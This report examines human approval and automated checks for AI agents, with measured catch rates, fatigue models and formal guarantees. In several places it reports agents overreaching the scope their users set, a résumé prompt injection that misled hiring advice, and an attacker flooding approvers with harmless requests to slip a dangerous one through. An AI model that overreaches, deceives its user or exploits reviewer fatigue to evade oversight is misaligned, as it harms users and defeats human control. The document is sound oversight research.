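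Approval also depended on the type of action. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 27 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 refused to let it call the airport unasked to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, so approving it was hardly a mistake. The measured value of c therefore depends on who decided which actions count as harmful, and on whether the approvers would agree.

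Another group in the study wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, and the reason for the higher approval rate is unclear. The result is still a reason not to assume that people become stricter after writing their own rules.

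An agent that misleads its user is harder to catch. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a note hidden in a résumé distorted the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts did worse than others. The 8.6% measures how many people noticed an attack, not how many refused a request, so it isn't a value of c. But it supports having the gate write the quote. Li and colleagues also found that effective warnings interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

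### Why asking more often can stop less

Adding actions to the list raises g, because more harmful actions trigger a prompt. It also adds prompts for harmless actions, which may lower c by tiring the approver or teaching them that the answer is always yes.

Suppose one protocol asks rarely but covers 60% of harmful actions (g = 0.6), and people catch 17% of the ones they are asked about (c = 0.17, the early rate in Anthropic's study). It stops about 10% of harmful actions. A second protocol asks about everything, so g is 1, but it stops only 5% because c has fallen to 0.05, the rate after 50 prompts. At these values of c, asking about everything would stop more harmful actions only if the selective protocol covered less than about 29% of them.

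Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 coding actions and an assumed fatigue curve. After ℓ prompts, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward. The protocol worked best when it sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones then got through. When it sent all of them, 57% got through.

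An attacker can exploit this by filling the queue with harmless requests before the dangerous one. In the simulation, a protocol that asked for confirmation of 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A protocol that asked for confirmation of 26% resisted the attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Turan stresses that these results come from the assumed curve, not from observing people. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers started at 17% instead of 100%, although it then fell by a similar proportion. Fewer prompts also don't always help. When a model filtered the requests in Yan's study, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven overreach actions, but they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than participants who saw every prompt. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, which may be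 too short for fatigue to matter.

Too many prompts can also eventually lower g, when users give up and turn them off. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises caution about reducing the number of prompts by learning from past approvals which actions to stop asking about, because repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It also suggests having prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

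### Should a model replace the person?

Anthropic's experiment supports letting automated checks replace most prompts. The check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it didn't get worse as the session went on. It also covers users who would otherwise turn prompts off. Someone who no longer has to approve hundreds of file edits could focus on the plan instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so people may still be supervising their agents even when they approve fewer actions.

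Anthropic gives the check the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. In an early test, the full check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. When Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

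The case for keeping people in charge of high-stakes actions is that users know things a model can't, such as whether they agreed to an action. The early version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the test of stated scope described earlier, Claude Code's check approved 67% of out-of-scope actions until someone stated the scope, compared with its 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands.

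Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still recommends human review there, but the average tester in its own experiment was not careful. The two positions therefore differ mainly on whether people do much better when they get only a few prompts about systems they own. Anthropic's experiment can't settle that, since its testers had nothing at stake. The early catch rate of 17% suggests that asking less often won't be enough unless the quotes also improve.

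A designer who uses both has to decide what happens when they disagree. The counts from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough estimate for two combinations it didn't test.

| Who can stop the command | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The automated check alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |
| The check, but the person can overrule it | 137 (13.0%) |

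The last row assumes people would approve the same commands after learning that the check had flagged them. A clear warning would probably make them more careful, so the real figure should be higher. But the difference between the last two rows is large enough that an "Approve anyway" button needs its own test. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves.

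The person also adds less than their catch rate suggests. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Catching six more commands may still be worthwhile if each would have destroyed a production database. For high-stakes actions, it is reasonable to require approval from both. For routine actions, the experiment supports using the check alone.

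### Measuring g and c in a product

A designer can estimate g by writing a list of harmful actions, sending them to the gate in a test environment and counting how many it holds. If the model's output triggers the confirmation request, the test has to run the whole agent, because the model may not send every harmful action to the gate.

Someone else should write the list, or at least check it. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. It labelled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers may differ less, but if one person wrote the list, g would still depend on that person's tolerance for risk.

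To estimate c, the designer can copy Anthropic's method and occasionally show a planted quote. In the subscription example, this could be "Cancel the home insurance. No other policy covers the house." The gate never runs the action, whatever the user answers, and immediately afterwards displays a message explaining that it was a test. The planted quotes should appear at random points, early and late in long sessions, so that the results show any effect of fatigue. The designer also has to count how often users refuse ordinary safe requests, because someone who refuses everything would score a perfect c.

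Users who know about the tests will probably read more carefully. This is good for safety, but it makes the measured c too high for a product without the tests, so the designer should keep them running for as long as anyone relies on c. Planted quotes also need to resemble the mistakes the agent makes. If they are all as obvious as the home insurance, c will measure how well users spot obvious mistakes and will be a poor measure of how well they spot subtler ones like the family music plan.

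## Writing a guarantee that others can verify

After proving what the gate prevents and measuring how well people decide what to approve, a designer still has to tell users, customers and auditors what they can rely on. A guarantee is a statement that a specific kind of event cannot happen, or happens with at most a stated probability, under listed assumptions. Many claims about human approval specify neither an event nor assumptions, so nobody could show that they are false.

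### The parts of an honest claim

A claim that others can check has seven parts.

1. The actions and systems it covers, including the software version and the accounts.
2. The event it excludes, described so that an outsider could recognise it in the records.
3. The assumptions it needs.
4. The evidence for each assumption, such as a proof, a test or a provider's written terms.
5. The person or organization that answers for each assumption.
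6. The harms it doesn't cover.
7. What ends its validity, such as a new software version or an expiry date.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices, and the agent's vendor claims that "a human approves every consequential action". A reviewer can check that the system keeps a log of approvals, but not much else. If a harmful payment was made without approval, the vendor can reply that the payment wasn't consequential. If it was approved, the claim doesn't specify who had to approve it or what that person had to see.

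A better version would read:

"Version 4 of the payment gate sends no payment from the main account unless the finance manager has approved that payee and amount, on their own phone, within the past hour. This assumes that only the gate has the bank login. The security team tests this every month and is responsible for it. The guarantee also assumes that nobody else can use the manager's phone, which has a fingerprint lock. The manager is responsible for keeping others from using it. The guarantee doesn't cover invoices that the agent fails to pay or false invoices that the manager approves. It ends when anyone changes the gate, the bank connection or the approver."

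A reviewer can try to break this in several ways:

- send a payment from the agent's machine without using the gate;
- change the amount after the manager approves;
- use one approval twice;
- wait 61 minutes after an approval, then try to run the payment;
- approve from another employee's phone;
- compare a month of bank statements with the gate's log.

If any of the first five attempts moves money, or the statements show a payment that the log doesn't, the claim is false.

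The comparison with the log needs records that an outsider can interpret. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that checks agents' actions against a written policy, and lists what an outside reviewer needs in each record: the action in a standard form with its hash, the policy version, a snapshot of the facts the gate considered, and the decision, with evidence of approval if a person had to give it. Each record must also link to the previous one, so that the reviewer can detect missing or reordered entries. The reviewer should be able to run the decision again on the same inputs and get the same answer.

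### Stating where a guarantee stops

Fatmi also lists what Faramesh doesn't guarantee. The policy may be wrong, since the gate only enforces the policy it has. An action may not match what anyone intended, or may have unexpected consequences. The people who run the system may deliberately authorise harm. And because the gate decides on each action separately, it doesn't prevent harm from a combination of actions unless the policy covers that combination.

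Faramesh's gate cannot distinguish a mistaken request from a deliberate one because Faramesh turns every request into a standard form before deciding. A mistaken request to cancel the family music plan and a deliberate one both become "cancel plan 7731", so the gate has to make the same decision in both cases.

Faramesh promises that no action can bypass the gate, and its table of attacks lists none that succeeded. But it also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. Coverage is one minus the share of attempts that ran without valid authorization, so by this measure about 7 in 10,000 did. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test. That may be right, but a guarantee that nothing bypasses the gate requires coverage of exactly 1, so a reviewer should ask to see those cases.

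Other systems have similar limits. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), which also routes every effect through a checkpoint, acknowledges that a program can carry out a harmful plan if each of its actions is authorized. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on what an agent can do through its tools, but excludes truthfulness and manipulation because checking them would require interpreting what the agent writes. Judging whether a quote misleads its reader also requires interpretation, so a proof about actions can't settle it.

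*Containment Verification* also describes how a proof can be correct but worthless. Suppose a designer proves that every recipient on the agent's list is approved, but the list is always empty in the designer's model of the system. The statement is then true for every run of the model but gives no information about the real agent's emails. A reviewer should therefore ask for an example of an action that the proved rule blocks.

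### Proving that each action keeps a contract

A designer can also require a proof for every action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a contract written in a formal language, and the agent must prove that each action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the Airlock can stay small while the agent does the difficult part.

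In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three rules that must hold at every moment:

- total commitments, including fees, stay at or below 2,000 euros;
- the passport goes only to the consulate;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Write C(s) if the situation s obeys these rules, and D(s, s′) if the action could lead from s to s′, counting the moments while it is still running. Before each action, the agent must prove that

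D(s, s′) implies C(s′)

for every s′ and for every rule-abiding s that fits what the agent can see. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a second hotel. It can prove that a booking capped at 1,100 euros keeps the budget, but no valid proof exists for 1,101. If the agent knew only that earlier commitments lay between 850 and 900 euros, the proof would have to work for 900 too. The agent must also prove that D allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, much like the rule about the empty list.

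In the example, the agency's untrustworthy agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one from a model and prompt that both parties chose at signing, and gets a 5. Repeating the request returns the same recorded 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It blocks both actions because no proof exists for either, not because it detects the bribe or the attack.

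The Airlock also holds 300 euros as the agency's fee. When the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family. Schneider's seller could take a payment and then do nothing, but the agency can't keep the fee that way because the Airlock itself starts the refund. The family still has no trip, however. The guarantee covers only the start of the payment or refund, because the bank might fail to complete it.

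The theorem rests on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the checker |
| The models include everything each tool can do | A booking tool that can charge more than its model allows |
| The contract starts within its rules, and the Airlock's own steps keep it there | A refund that starts too late |
| The Airlock runs exactly the action it checked, in time | Someone changes the hotel after the check |
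| The records match the world | A hotel charges a fee that never reaches the record |
| The rules express the protection the parties want | A missing rule |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own login to the booking site |

None of these assumptions is about the agent's honesty or skill. The last one limits what the agent can reach, whatever it intends. A company can therefore replace the agent with a newer model without justifying the assumptions again.

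The assumption about the rules is the hardest to check. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every action could comply with the contract, and the family could still end up with a useless trip. A family that signs such a contract approves one long quote instead of many short ones. It can still misread the quote or overlook what is missing from it.

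Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording whether the parties have proved each assumption, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk with measures such as tests, or knowingly accepted the risk. They also warn that a promise to pay for a failure is not evidence that it won't happen. They checked their theorems with the proof language Lean, but haven't yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how well people can write the contracts.

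### Bounding the risk of acting on wrong facts

Sometimes the agent can't prove that an action is safe because it isn't sure of the facts. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a gate for agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. The gate lists the plausible worlds, which are the sets of facts that fit the evidence, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them.

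In the paper's example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a note. It remembers that a certain folder is disposable and that a certain address is approved. In one plausible world, both memories are right. In a second, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would do damage. In a third, the address is out of date or an attacker planted it. The gate allows neither action until the agent has checked who owns the folder and looked up the address.

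The gate scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence and keeps as plausible those that score at or below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using past cases in which the true world is known. With 2,000 such cases and a target risk α of 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest score among the true worlds. If new cases resemble the old ones, the gate keeps the true world at least 95% of the time.

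If the true world is among those the gate kept, an action that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. An unsafe action can therefore run only when the true world is missing, which has a probability of at most α. If there is also a probability β that the gate never listed the true world, the bound becomes α + β.

In a simulation with α = 5%, the gate allowed an unsafe action in 2.6% of cases and the agent completed 97.4% of its tasks. An agent that simply acted on the most likely world did something unsafe in 41.2% of cases. Without the extra checks, the gate was just as safe, but the agent completed only 44.7% of its tasks. When the gate failed to list the true world in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

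The bound applies to one decision. If each of twelve cancellations carries a 5% risk, the total risk could reach 60%. To keep the total at 5%, the designer would have to allow only about 0.4% per cancellation. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing up a total risk in this way. They also warn that the bound can fail when tools, users or attackers change, because new cases then no longer resemble the old ones.

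A confirmation protocol could use the same idea before it asks for approval. If the storage plan could plausibly hold shared photos, the gate would check the account before writing the quote.

### Guarantees for agents that ask a mentor

Learning theorists have studied agents that ask a person for help when unsure and need less help over time. The person, called a mentor, chooses the agent's action instead of approving one the agent proposes.

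*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that considers many models of how the world might work. It selects the most likely models until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It lets a human mentor choose instead if the mentor might do much better or if every plan could turn out worthless.

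They proved that if the share is close enough to 100%, such an agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The designer doesn't have to know what the event is. For any event in a broad class, the agent's models include one that matches the true model until the event happens and then predicts no reward. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so their relative credibility stays about the same. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore continues to take the no-reward model into account and avoids the event.

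The theorem assumes only that the mentor's way of choosing is among the countably many that the agent considers. It allows the mentor to cause the event, so one must trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe before concluding that one probably won't happen. In general, the agent also needs far too much computation to be built.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

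*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to settings where actions change the environment permanently. This result needs stronger assumptions about the mentor. The mentor must follow one fixed policy, which may be imperfect, and the mentor's choice in one case must also be nearly as good in similar cases. The agent only becomes as safe as the mentor, so if the mentor avoids catastrophe 90% of the time, the guarantee approaches 90%.

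A designer can't simply replace the mentor with someone who approves quotes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never stumble into a complicated failure might still fail to recognise the steps leading to it. Real approvers also may not follow a fixed policy, since Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session. An approver's decision may not carry over to a similar case, as Bindschaedler and colleagues found when they reused past decisions.

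### What 300 clean trials show

Many assumptions have no proof, and testing is the only evidence for them. Suppose a tester sends 300 independent requests to a gate and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. If the rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one failure. When no trial fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

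The trials must be independent. If the tester runs ten different requests 30 times each, and the gate always treats the same request the same way, there are only ten independent trials and the bound is about 26%. EffectMatch's tests may have this problem, because the 117 faulty runs it rejected were 39 different cases, each run three times. The bound is 2.5% for 117 independent trials and 7.4% for 39. Neither bound would apply to the faults of a real agent, because the researchers chose the faults themselves.

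The tester also has to set the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. A gate that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test. If the vendor repeats the whole test ten times and publishes only the best result, that chance rises to about 40%.

A bound from testing holds only for cases like those tested. An attacker looks for the cases that the tester left out, and may need only one. So a designer should use a proof or a hard restriction to guard against attackers where possible, and keep statistical bounds for ordinary mistakes.

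### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it.

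Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A confirmation button also wouldn't be enough by itself. A provider would find it hard to argue that approvers who click through nearly everything oversee the system effectively, so measured approval rates could matter to a regulator too.

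None of this applies yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that cancels a household's subscriptions almost certainly wouldn't, so its designer has little guidance from the Act on what to promise.

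### The guarantee for the subscription agent

The full guarantee starts with what it covers and what it excludes:

"This guarantee covers version 1 of the gate and every cancellation, payment or deletion that the agent requests in the accounts connected to it. No such action runs unless the account holder has approved a quote for exactly that action, either at the time or in advance as a default. Each approval works once. The gate never allows cancellations whose quoted fees total more than the account holder's $100 limit."

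The guarantee excludes only actions that the account holder hasn't approved, so it stays true even when they are tired. The theorem needs perfect approval because it excludes actions whose quotes the approver would reject. The designer should separately publish how often users catch planted harmful quotes.

The guarantee's assumptions come next.

| Assumption | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
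| The agent can reach the accounts only through the gate | Monthly attempts to cancel a test plan without the gate | The developer |
| The gate runs exactly what it quoted, and only once | A machine-checked model, and 3,000 tests with altered or repeated requests | The developer |
| Only the account holder can approve | The approval key never leaves their phone | The developer for the key, the account holder for the phone |
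| The quoted fees are current | The gate rechecks each fee just before it cancels | The developer |

The guarantee then lists the four harms that can happen even if every assumption holds, with the control for each.

| Residual harm | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never proposes to cancel the annual plan | A list from twelve months of card statements, an alert at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, and a default at 10 p.m. on Thursday | A subscription is missing from the statements, or the gate has no login |
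| A cancellation deletes shared photos | A quote with the number of files and the deletion date, and a refusal if the gate can't read the account | The provider deletes the files earlier than its terms state |
| The user and the agent mean different music plans | A list of all music plans on the account, with who used each one | The provider's records show the wrong listener |
| The fees add up to 120 dollars | One list of all fees, and the 100-dollar limit | The household loses several services it would have missed only in combination |

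It also doesn't cover harm that the account holder knowingly accepts, such as deleting a sister's saved films.

The last part says that the guarantee ends when the developer changes the gate or a provider changes how its accounts connect to the gate, and starts again once the new version passes the tests. The guarantee also ends if the account holder gives the agent a password. Changing the agent's model doesn't end it, because none of its assumptions are about the agent's behaviour. But any published figure for how often the agent overlooks a subscription would need a new test.

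### A short version that stays true

A user could fairly object that this is useless. Someone who wants to cancel a few subscriptions won't read two tables, and a long list of exceptions can look like a way for the developer to avoid blame. A user who doesn't read the qualified claim may be no better informed than one who is told "a human approves every consequential action".

The full version is mainly for reviewers, who need the details to test it. Users need something they can read in a few seconds, and it has to stay true without the rest. The designer can leave out evidence and assumptions that the user has no way to check, as long as a link leads to them. The short version should keep the assumptions that depend on the user and the harms that the user can help prevent. For the subscription agent, it could read:

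"This agent can't cancel, pay for or delete anything in your connected accounts unless you approve it first. Don't give it your passwords. It can miss a subscription, and cancelling can have effects we don't know about, so check the list before Friday and save anything you want to keep."

This is hardly longer than a typical permission prompt, and it gives the user something to do. A user who believed the shorter "You're always in control" might not check the list, and a subscription missing from the list would renew on Friday.
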